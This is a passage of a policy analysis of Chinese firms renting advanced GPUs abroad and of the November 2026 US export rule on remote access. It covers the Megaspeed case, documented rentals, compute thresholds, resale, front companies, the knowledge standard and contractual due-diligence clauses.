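According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the statement announced no charges and did not say how many chips or how much money was involved. The report also describes a dispute over the handover of the case. The New York Times had written that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's top lawyer approached investigators, citing the consent of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered.

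On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS did not say in the rule that anyone had diverted chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said investigations were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around US export controls.

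All the companies involved deny wrongdoing. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed said that it complied with US and local law, that it had cooperated with US inspections and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

The imports, the agreement with Apex, the criminal investigation and the Entity List additions are well documented, but the claim that chips reached China depends mainly on unnamed sources. The strongest physical evidence is a set of advanced chips that, according to the Financial Times, BIS found still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024. US officials took this as a sign of possible diversion. It is suggestive, but a data center operator may also take delivery of chips before its building has enough power or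 cooling.

Counting the hardware would resolve more than further payment records could. The rental and the alleged smuggling draw on the same stock of chips, and a GPU that has gone to China cannot also be serving Alibaba from a rack in Malaysia. At the price Indosat paid, about $43,000 per chip including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 106,000 Blackwells. Investigators can compare the serial numbers on the import documents with those of the machines actually running. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to lead what the company calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Because Megaspeed is paying for that count, outsiders will want to see the serial numbers as well as the total.

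### Rentals and reseller deals make up most of the record

Nine of the named users rented computing power, planned to rent it, or allegedly rented it. This count excludes SenseTime, because its employees described purchases rather than rentals, and Sichuan University, because it bought a model's output.

| User | Supplier or intermediary | Reported scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Other companies' clusters | A100s, number unknown | Employees |
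| Shenzhen University | Yunda, for an AWS account | About $28,000 | Tender document |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS (the lab says it did not buy) | About $25,800 planned | Tender document |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Hefei Advanced Computing Center; cloud unknown | 4,000 A100s | Tender documents |
| ByteDance | Oracle; later Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 Blackwells planned in Malaysia | Press reports |
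| INF Tech | Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwells | Press report |
| Tencent | Datasection, through a third party | Much of about 15,000 Blackwells | Press report |
| Moonshot AI | Unnamed party in Thailand | Unknown | Official's accusation |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed | Prepayment of up to $474 million in one agreement | Corporate records and unnamed sources |

Eight of the nine cases are rentals or reseller deals, if Zhejiang Lab's plan counts. The ninth, Moonshot, may be one too, but the official did not describe the arrangement in the post. Companies that rented thousands of chips negotiated for them, while the two buyers that named AWS wanted ordinary cloud accounts and expected to spend less than $30,000 each.

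None of the nine cases is known to have involved a stolen account or one that its holder lent without the provider's knowledge. Shenzhen University's purchase might have involved such an account if Yunda had no permission to resell, and Moonshot's alleged access might have involved one too.

This absence is weaker evidence than it looks. While renting was legal, a Chinese company that wanted thousands of GPUs could sign a contract in its own name or through a subsidiary, so it had no need to borrow an account and risk losing it halfway through a training run. Hidden use would also leave few public traces, because purchases of stolen credentials don't appear in public tenders.

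The absence of public cases is compatible with hidden use being either rare or common, because nobody knows how likely a hidden arrangement is to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of becoming public. If there were 58 of them, the chance that none came to light would still be about 5%. If each had only a 1% chance of becoming public, there could be nearly 300, and the chance that none came to light would be about the same.

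### How the cases came to light

Journalists first reported eight of the nine cases. They found three through tender documents and the other five through employees, other unnamed sources, or corporate and trade records. The ninth, the accusation against Moonshot, came from an official.

Megaspeed is a partial exception, since Commerce began investigating it in 2024, long before the press coverage of November 2026. But Commerce was looking for chips that someone had moved, and journalists revealed the details of the rentals to Alibaba. The timing of the coverage was also partly chance. ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) links the company to a crisis at Nvidia, and a similar company without such a connection might have attracted far less attention.

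Court files from this period are a poor source of cloud cases, because prosecutors had no reason to charge anyone merely for renting computing power to a Chinese company. In their joint statement, the two departments listed six investigations under the Trump administration that had led to charges against 17 people, all for allegedly smuggling semiconductors.

No public report on any of the nine begins with a cloud provider noticing something odd in a customer's account. Providers may well have noticed such things and acted on them, but a provider that closes a suspicious account has little reason to announce it, and before November 2026 it often had no export violation to report. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how often providers' own checks find a restricted user.

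### What this sample misses

Tender documents cover universities, state laboratories and other public buyers. A private AI developer does not have to publish its purchases, so a search like Reuters's would miss it. Even public buyers may ask only for a number of servers and let the winning bidder choose the cloud, as the institute in Suzhou did. Reuters found 11 entities in more than 50 documents, but the total number of computing tenders in China over that year is unknown, so the result does not give a rate.

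Press reports, by contrast, are more likely to cover large deals. A contract for 15,000 GPUs involves lenders, server makers, a building and often a listed company that must inform its shareholders, and documents or employees from any of the parties can reveal the deal. Renting 400 GPUs from a neocloud involves far fewer people. Medium-sized rentals by private companies are probably the worst documented, because they are too large for a university's budget and too small to interest the financial press. The invented front company in the previous section, with 512 GPUs, falls in this range.

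The public record also covers some countries better than others. Journalists used Singapore's company registry and Malaysian trade data to trace Megaspeed's ownership and imports. A similar business would be harder to find where such records are closed or expensive, so a lack of press coverage there would not show that none exists.

The largest gap is how often Chinese companies will now look for someone else to hold their cloud contracts. Every case here began before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies required a license. Some of the contracts run for years, and Megaspeed's agreements with Apex extend to 2028. A customer with such a contract can apply for a license, give up the capacity or look for someone else to hold the contract. The cases from 2023 to 2026 are a poor guide to how often customers will choose the last option, because Chinese companies had little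 reason to do so until November 2026.

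## Which of these arrangements does US law forbid?

Since November 19, 2026, US law has required a license to supply a Chinese company with a large amount of advanced computing power from a data center abroad, even through intermediaries. The threshold is equivalent to about 757 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting a Chinese company less than that remains mostly legal. On the most natural reading of the rule, renting it any number of chips located in the United States also remains mostly legal.

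### Why renting was not exporting

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a single foreign country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to regulate all three. Each involves an item, such as a chip or a copy of a program, and renting time on a GPU doesn't move either of these.

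*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion put computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud outside the EAR, and that BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. An advisory opinion is an official answer to a question about how the rules apply. BIS treated hosted software similarly, so a company could let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

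BIS wrote the first opinion more than a decade before the export controls on AI chips began in October 2022. Under the same reasoning, Chinese companies could then rent chips that they could not buy.

Treasury sanctions generally forbid Americans to provide services, including cloud services, to people and companies whose assets the US has blocked. The EAR also restrict what Americans may do to support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, even if no item crosses a border. In a policy statement of May 2025, BIS applied these limits to AI training for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous website, summarizes BIS's position as a warning that giving restricted users cloud access can trigger a license requirement. That is true but easy to misread. The requirement depended on what the supplier knew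 about the purpose of the work, so a provider renting GPUs to a Chinese shopping site, for example, had no reason to apply for a license.

By contrast, supplying chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies has required a license since November 17, 2023. Some in the industry began to doubt that this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licenses because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to that confusion.

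The 2023 requirement may also have covered some of the rentals. Under the guidance, it covers chips that are "for" companies with a Chinese parent. If a supplier ships 10,000 GPUs to a building in Japan and a Chinese company has reserved the building's entire capacity, the chips are arguably for that company, even though a Japanese company owns them. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments with Chinese remote users, and the dispute may depend on what "for" means. If BIS reads the word broadly and is right, some suppliers in the large rentals of 2024 to 2026 needed a license when they delivered the chips, although the customers' remote use was legal.

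### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule still doesn't define logging in to a computer as an export. Instead it attaches a condition to the chip. Under a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center supplying a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent is. The section also covers servers that contain the chips, along with related software and technology. (BIS writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI", following a recent executive order.)

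BIS applies the license requirement to "direct or indirect access" and to computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company. This wording matters most for resale. If a data center in Thailand rents GPUs to a Thai reseller, and the reseller rents them to a developer in Shenzhen, the developer has indirect access. Whether the arrangement needs a license does not depend on the number of contracts in between, but a longer chain can leave some of the companies unaware that it needs one.

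The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data center in Osaka buys chips for Japanese customers in 2025 and signs up a large Chinese developer in 2027. Although the chips haven't moved, BIS treats the change in end use as a new in-country transfer, so the data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now holds the chips took no part in the original sale.

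Under US export controls, a data center operator that only hosts its tenants' servers may now need a license itself if it learns what a tenant is doing. This is a large change for such operators. Greenberg Traurig noted in late 2025 that they may have assumed export controls were not much of a concern for them.

Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the restrictions either. Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally don't cover foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts. Morrison Foerster reports that companies can't rely on this rule if they know of a prohibited end use at any point in the supply chain.

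BIS will review license applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling the same hardware to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) opened case-by-case review for some shipments to China itself, including Nvidia's H200, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore now has better prospects if a cloud provider applies to rent it 2,000 H200s than if a server maker applies to sell them.

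The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show each user of a shop or social network. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, since both run recommender systems on a huge scale. It is also hard to police, because the same GPU can rank videos and train a language model. The legality of a rental may therefore depend on its stated purpose, which is the least reliable part of a signup check.

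Data centers that were already supplying a restricted company above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Filing an application by then is not enough, so a slow review at BIS could leave a data center without a license even if it applied promptly. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This penalty threatens a data center's next purchase of chips more directly than its current service, but it is still serious for a neocloud that must buy each new generation of GPUs to stay in business.

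The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who will use them. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, but a Malaysian neocloud needs one. When the neocloud applies, BIS can ask about its customers before the chips arrive. For Amazon's data center, BIS has to rely more on Amazon's own checks.

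All of this is in an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while BIS collects comments through January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main subjects of those comments to include the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power.

### How many chips exceed the threshold?

BIS set the threshold at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It can perform half as many 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is the same at that length.

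Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 757 H100s are within the threshold and 758 exceed it. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

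Each documented rental is well above or well below the threshold. A single server with eight H100s, about the size of Shenzhen University's purchase, reaches 1% of it. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia exceed it about sevenfold, and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance in Malaysia exceed it more than a hundredfold. The rule would therefore have covered the largest foreign rentals that journalists uncovered, unless the recommender exception applied, but not the small university purchases.

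A company just under the threshold can still train a large model. If its 757 H100s again achieve 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need about 386 days to complete 10^25. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Switching to 333 B200s would not shorten the training, because TPP already accounts for their speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time to about 193 days if the chips stayed equally busy.

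A training run of more than a year is slow, but strong models have needed less computation than this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its 2024 V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same speed per chip, 757 GPUs would finish that training in about 153 days. The threshold slows the training of very large models in one place, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from doing serious AI development on rented chips abroad.

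TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 758 H100s for one day exceeds 12,000,000 TPP with about 18,000 chip-hours of use, while one that rents 757 for a year stays below that limit with 6.6 million. A provider therefore needs to know how many chips a customer had at once, because it can't tell from total chip-hours whether the customer exceeded the limit.

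The total also depends on which chips count together. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two sites in Malaysia. Each group has a TPP of about 7.9 million and is within the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million. Many of a large cloud provider's neighboring data centers could fit this description. Companies might try to stay under the threshold by dividing their work among sites that aren't linked.

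It is less clear whether the computing power rented to several restricted customers must be added together. BIS writes about supplying "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes about "companies" and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese-headquartered customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same building would have 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together. A cautious data center operator would use the combined figure until BIS clarifies the point.

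### Are data centers in the United States covered?

The new BIS control almost certainly does not apply to data centers in the United States, even though BIS describes it as applying to data centers "wherever located". A license is required only when someone exports a chip, reexports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. Installing a GPU in Texas is none of these, even if the chip came from a factory in Taiwan, because it then entered the United States. Renting that GPU to a Chinese developer is none of these either, because the chip stays in the United States and an in-country transfer can only take place abroad.

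BIS's other descriptions support this reading. Its summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release refers to data centers "in third countries". "Wherever located" then means any foreign country, including close allies such as Japan. The one complication is that if a US data center and a Canadian one operate as a unified whole, BIS might count the chips in the US toward the total when deciding whether the chips in Canada need a license.

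A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could therefore rent the same number of chips in Virginia without a license under § 744.24, if a provider there would accept it as a customer. ByteDance reportedly had this kind of arrangement with Oracle in the United States. US investigators can obtain records and seize machines far more easily on US soil, which is some reason to treat it differently, but the computing power is just as useful to the customer.

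The Diffusion Rule would have addressed part of this gap by controlling the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. It created an export classification for the weights of certain advanced models. Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that the rule also added a red flag for US cloud providers that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and hand over the weights. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights.

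### Resale

Above the threshold and outside the United States, resale to a restricted company requires a license whether or not the provider authorized it. AWS's contract bans resale, so a customer that sells GPU time to a French company breaches the contract but does not break export law. A reseller with AWS's approval can still help cause a violation if its customer is a large developer in Shenzhen.

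The company in the earlier example had rented 1,000 GPUs and wanted to sell time on 700 of them. Selling all of that time to one Chinese company requires no license under § 744.24 if the 700 GPUs are H100s, which have a total TPP of 11.1 million, but does require one if they are B200s, which have a total of 25.2 million.

When resale does require a license, it is unclear whether the reseller must apply for it. The data center's owner and operator are clear candidates because they control the chips, while a reseller may have only a login. BIS's phrase "other party making the transfer" could include a reseller that changes who benefits from the chips, but nobody has tested whether a company can transfer hardware it has never possessed. Until BIS or a court answers this, a reseller that doesn't want to disclose its customers may be able to argue that someone else must apply.

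### Lending

The rule covers access whether or not the user pays, so it treats lending the same as resale. If a Singapore company lets its partner in Shenzhen use 400 B200s in Malaysia for free, it has supplied 14.4 million TPP to a restricted company.

The rule depends on where the company receiving the computing power has its headquarters, not where its engineers are. An engineer in Shenzhen who works directly for an independent Singapore company can log in and train that company's model, but a Shenzhen company's team can't avoid the rule by flying to Singapore and working from a hotel. The rule is harder to apply to outside contractors. If a Shenzhen firm maintains a Singapore company's cluster, the work is for the Singapore company, but the Shenzhen firm arguably has access as well. A literal reading of "to or for" would cover this arrangement, so the two companies would be wise to ask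 BIS before relying on a narrower reading.

### Front companies

A front company with a Chinese ultimate parent is itself a restricted user. A locally owned one is not, but if it rents chips on behalf of a Chinese developer, the computing power is still "for" that developer. A front company can therefore hide a violation but doesn't make the arrangement legal.

The invented front company from earlier, with nine employees and 512 GPUs in Malaysia, may still be within the law on remote access. If the GPUs are H100s, their TPP is about 8.1 million, or 68% of the threshold, and the developer in Shenzhen could have rented them openly from any willing provider. The front company lied about the purpose of the work, which may breach its contract and could amount to fraud, but § 744.24 wouldn't forbid the arrangement. If the GPUs were B200s, their TPP would be about 18.4 million, above the threshold,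 and everyone who knowingly took part in the supply would be at legal risk.

The same appears to hold if the developer is on the Entity List, because that list restricts shipments of items and the reasoning of the 2009 opinion still applies below the threshold. AWS's terms allow it to turn away every listed company, but a provider that does so is stricter than the law on this point.

The 2018 act sets the maximum civil penalty per violation at $374,474, according to Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For cloud contracts, twice the transaction value will often be the larger amount. The front company in the example pays its reseller about $958,000 a month, so a penalty based on one month's payment could reach $1.9 million.

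### Takeover

Export law has little to do with stolen accounts, because neither the provider nor the customer has knowingly supplied anyone. The thief violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, regardless of nationality or the number of chips involved. Few thieves would exceed the threshold anyway, because access to clusters that large is hard to steal.

If the account holder has sold its credentials, the arrangement is closer to resale. The seller has deliberately handed over access to the chips, and above the threshold it may have indirectly supplied a restricted company. It may claim it didn't know who the buyer was. The strength of that defense depends on what a seller is legally expected to find out.

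### What Congress and BIS have pending

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access without tying the control to the movement or use of a chip. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee and warns that it could substantially expand the compliance burden on companies that use the cloud. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

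BIS's November rule does part of what the bill was meant to do, but the bill would still matter for data centers in the United States. Chips there are already subject to the EAR, so the bill would let BIS require a license when a restricted company uses them from abroad. BIS could also drop the theory that taking on a new cloud customer amounts to transferring the hardware, which is probably the part of the November rule most open to legal challenge. The bill wouldn't forbid any rental by itself, because BIS would first have to write rules under it.

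The other pending measure concerns the Entity List, which has traditionally applied only to the companies it names. In September 2025 BIS published a rule applying the list's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule for one year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will take effect after that date unless BIS acts again.

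The affiliates rule would change little for remote access by Chinese companies, because § 744.24 is already based on a company's ultimate parent and the Entity List doesn't generally govern cloud use. It would matter more for the supply of chips. Under the rule, whether Aivres could keep buying from Nvidia after the US listed Inspur would have depended on whether Inspur owned at least half of Aivres. The rule would also affect listed companies outside China, such as Megaspeed in Singapore. The restrictions would apply to a new Megaspeed subsidiary from its first day, whereas today the subsidiary would not be on the Entity List until BIS added it.

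## Who has to know the end user when a reseller stands in between?

US law does not require a cloud provider to identify everyone who uses its chips through a reseller. A data center abroad must investigate its customers, and it needs a license if it knows, or deliberately avoids learning, that one of them is passing a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Exporters face the most detailed duty to name end users in advance when they ship chips to China itself.

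### The 2024 proposal on foreign resellers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that every US provider of rented computing keep a written customer identification program, its term for a KYC procedure. The proposal carried out the 2021 executive order against foreign hackers. That order called for records of each foreign customer's name, address and identity number, means and source of payment, email and phone number, and the internet addresses from which they used the account, with dates and times.

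*BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) explains that the proposal would have required providers to verify both new and existing customers, including their beneficial owners. US resellers would have needed their own verification programs. US providers would have been responsible for making sure that each of their foreign resellers ran an adequate program, and for ending their relationship with any that didn't. A foreign reseller could have saved work by agreeing to adopt the provider's program.

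Under this arrangement, the provider has to know how the reseller checks its customers, but not necessarily who they are. In the invented three-layer example, the Singapore reseller would have checked the front company, found a local founder who owned all the shares, and filed the result. The US provider could have complied fully without hearing of the front company or the developer in Shenzhen.

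The proposal applied rechecking mainly to the program as a whole. Providers would have told Commerce that they and their foreign resellers had a program, and certified information about it every year. That is much weaker than checking each customer every year. The login records in the 2021 order are closer to what a reviewer needs, because the order tied them to ongoing verification of who controls the account.

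Commerce also proposed two measures that went beyond identification. Providers would have reported foreign customers' training runs for large AI models that could help hackers, and Commerce asked which red flags should create a presumption that such training was under way. After an investigation, Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular foreigners or for a whole country. It could have done so only on grounds of malicious cyber activity, so it could not have restricted a Chinese company's account just because the company rented GPUs to train a chatbot.

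The proposal would have missed most of the large rentals that journalists later uncovered. It covered US providers and their resellers, but according to McClafferty and Mince, Commerce had clarified that it did not cover US providers' foreign subsidiaries. Indosat in Indonesia, which supplied INF Tech, and Datasection in Japan, which supplied Tencent, were not US providers and did not resell a US provider's cloud.

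Comments closed in April 2024, and companies would have had up to a year to comply with a final rule. The proposal was still not final in spring 2026, when the article in Issues described providers as having no binding duty to verify anyone. The November 2026 rule didn't adopt the proposal either. That rule amends the export regulations, while the 2024 proposal rests on emergency powers against cyberattacks.

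### What an exporter must find out before shipping to China

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips up to about the power of Nvidia's H200 that are exported from the United States to China and Macau. For BIS to review an application case by case rather than presume a denial, the exporter must certify several things about the company that will receive the chips.

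The recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the exporter must send BIS a description of them. The exporter must also list the cloud customers expected to use the chips remotely that are located, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent, in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter gets the names from the recipient, or from anyone else in the deal who knows them.

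Suppose Nvidia applies to ship H200s to a Chinese cloud company. The cloud company tells Nvidia who will rent the chips, and Nvidia passes the list to BIS. Ordinary Chinese companies can be on it, but the cloud company must keep out companies on the Entity List, military and military-intelligence users, and anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

When the recipient rents out the chips, some of these duties extend to its customers. The exporter must verify, through the recipient if necessary, that those customers won't give an excluded party access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. The customers also may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS. These rules cover a case that login checks miss, in which a customer trains a model under its own name and then delivers it to a military laboratory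 that never logged in.

All of this depends heavily on the recipient's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certification by any method it thinks appropriate, but it doesn't say how many certifications it will check or how often. It estimates that the paperwork for a license application takes 29.7 minutes, which is too little time to investigate the customers listed.

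The list also dates from the exporter's license application and describes the users that the recipient intends to serve at that time. The rule sets no schedule for updating it, although BIS can attach further conditions to an individual license. A customer that signs up with the Chinese cloud a month after the chips arrive would not be on the list.

A recipient that lies to Nvidia on the list may still be breaking US law, because the export regulations forbid false statements to BIS even when a company makes them through somebody else. But if the recipient operates only in China, the US can do little to it beyond cutting off its supply.

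### Due diligence under the November 2026 rule

Under BIS's rule for data centers outside China, data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". They have to find out whether anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. The rule does not center on a list of end users.

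This inquiry is broader than the test for a license, which depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A 15% shareholder in Shenzhen doesn't make a Singapore startup a restricted company. The data center still has to look for that stake, and finding it gives the data center a reason to ask whether the shareholder is also the startup's main client.

BIS's summary of these duties does not mention resellers. If a data center in Malaysia rents GPUs to a reseller in Singapore, the reseller is plainly its customer. The phrase "their customers" doesn't make clear whether the data center must also investigate the reseller's own customers. Not investigating them would be unwise, since the license requirement covers indirect access. But a data center that checks its reseller thoroughly and accepts the reseller's statement about everyone else could argue that it has complied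 with the rule.

A server maker further up the chain has the same problem. Before it ships to the data center, it has to consider whom the data center will serve, though it may never have dealt with those companies. Morrison Foerster advises companies throughout the chain to reassess their customer checks and contracts promptly.

### What counts as knowledge

The duty to get a license under the November rule depends on "knowledge", which has a wider meaning in export law than in everyday speech. According to a footnote in Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an online copy of an older version of the regulations, the word includes "reason to know" and "encompasses more than positive knowledge". The definition in § 772.1 of the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known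 facts or willfully avoided learning them.

Suppose the invented front company's 512 GPUs are B200s, enough to exceed the threshold. If the company tells the reseller about its client in Shenzhen, the reseller has positive knowledge. If it says nothing, but engineers who sign their emails with the developer's name keep asking the reseller for technical help, the reseller is probably aware of a high probability. If a manager blocks a compliance officer's request for the front company's client contracts for fear of losing the account, that is willful avoidance. If the file looks normal and nobody at the reseller has had cause to wonder, the reseller probably has no knowledge.

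The reseller's knowledge isn't automatically attributed to the data center. According to Morrison Foerster, the control depends on what the exporter, reexporter or transferor knows at the time of the transaction. A server maker that learns about the Shenzhen developer a year after delivery did not violate this control by delivering. But the EAR separately forbid a company from servicing or dealing further in an item once it knows that a violation involving the item has occurred.

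### Does this reward providers that don't look?

On one view, a knowledge standard puts careful providers at a disadvantage. A provider that investigates its resellers' customers may find one it has to drop, while a competitor that doesn't investigate keeps the revenue and can truthfully say it didn't know.

The usual reply is that such ignorance offers no protection. BIS's longstanding guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A company that ignores a red flag can be treated as having known what it would have learned by asking, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually increases the penalty.

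That reply works well against a provider that ignored a warning, but less well against one that never collected the facts that could have raised one. Under the same guidance, an exporter has no duty to check what its customer says unless there are red flags or the rules expressly require it. In the invented example, the suspicious fact was that 40 people used the account of a company with nine employees. A provider that never asks how many employees its customers have won't notice such a mismatch. BIS has a case if the provider's emails show that it dropped the question to avoid trouble, but probably not if nobody thought to ask.

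The provider may have a financial incentive to keep the customer. At the earlier price of $2.20 per chip-hour, it takes in about $9.7 million a year from the 512 GPUs. At an illustrative profit margin of 30%, it earns $2.9 million. The largest civil penalty, twice the value of the transactions, would be about $19.5 million. A provider that cared only about money would keep the customer unless it thought the chance of paying that penalty was above 15%. If BIS had a one in five chance of discovering the arrangement and a one in four chance of then proving knowledge, the combined chance would be 5%, and the expected penalty about $970,000.

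Besides fines, a foreign company risks being put on the Entity List. BIS can list a company because of a risk of diversion, as it did with Megaspeed, without proving that the company knew anything. BIS names such listings among the possible consequences for foreigners involved in evading the November rule. A neocloud in Malaysia could lose its supply of new GPUs this way, and with it its whole business, even if it didn't know who the end user was. A US provider faces less of this risk because the Entity List is for foreign parties.

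The objection is therefore strongest for US providers and for facts that nobody has to collect. A duty to collect specific facts about every large customer, whether or not anything looks wrong, would answer much of the objection. "Robust due diligence" is a step toward such a duty, and its value will depend on the minimum BIS will accept as robust.

BIS has already tried a stricter approach to ownership. Its suspended rule on companies at least 50% owned by listed parties added a red flag that "creates an affirmative duty", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is, and if it can't, it must resolve the doubt or get a license before going ahead. A similar duty for resale would give sellers a reason to stop when they can't identify the end user, which they can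 now use as an excuse to continue.

### Passing the duty down by contract

A provider that has no dealings with a reseller's customers can still require the reseller, by contract, to question them and to put the same terms in its contracts with the next company down. The most important terms are the rights to learn who the customers are, inspect records, and end the service.

A useful disclosure clause requires the reseller to report each customer's name and owners, the number and type of chips the customer uses, and the dates of use. The provider can then compare the total with its own usage records. If the Singapore reseller rents 2,048 GPUs but its list accounts for only 1,900, the provider can ask who is using the other 148.

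An audit clause lets the provider, or an accountant it appoints, inspect contracts, invoices and login records. An audit of the Singapore reseller would show that the front company has nine employees, and comparing this with the provider's logs would expose the mismatch. But the contract with the Shenzhen developer is in the front company's files, which the auditor can inspect only if the reseller's contract with the front company grants that right.

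A provider may be reluctant to use its right to end the service if its only remedy is to terminate the whole reseller. To stop the front company's 512 GPUs, it would have to cut off 1,536 that serve other customers. At $2.20 per chip-hour, it would give up about $2.4 million a month in legitimate business on top of the $811,000 from the front company. A clause that lets the provider suspend one customer's machines is a more credible threat.

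#### Where the contracts fail

The provider has no contract with the end user, the Shenzhen developer, so it can't demand the developer's records or sue it for breaking the reseller's terms. The provider can switch the machines off, but it has to suspect something first. If one company in the chain leaves the clauses out of its customer's contract, they don't bind anyone below that point, and the provider may not find out until it tries to enforce them.

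Foreign secrecy laws can also deter resellers from sharing customer records. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A reseller in China therefore takes a legal risk if it sends customer records to a US provider knowing that the provider may pass them to BIS. The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures over the November rule, so it is unlikely to grant such approval readily.

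Resellers sometimes claim a broader legal right to secrecy than they have. Privacy laws in Europe and much of Asia protect information about individuals, which can include an engineer's login records, but they rarely protect a corporate customer's name or the number of GPUs it rents. A more common reason to withhold those details is commercial, since a reseller may fear that the provider will sell to its customers directly. An independent auditor would address that concern by reviewing the customer list and reporting to the provider only when something is wrong.

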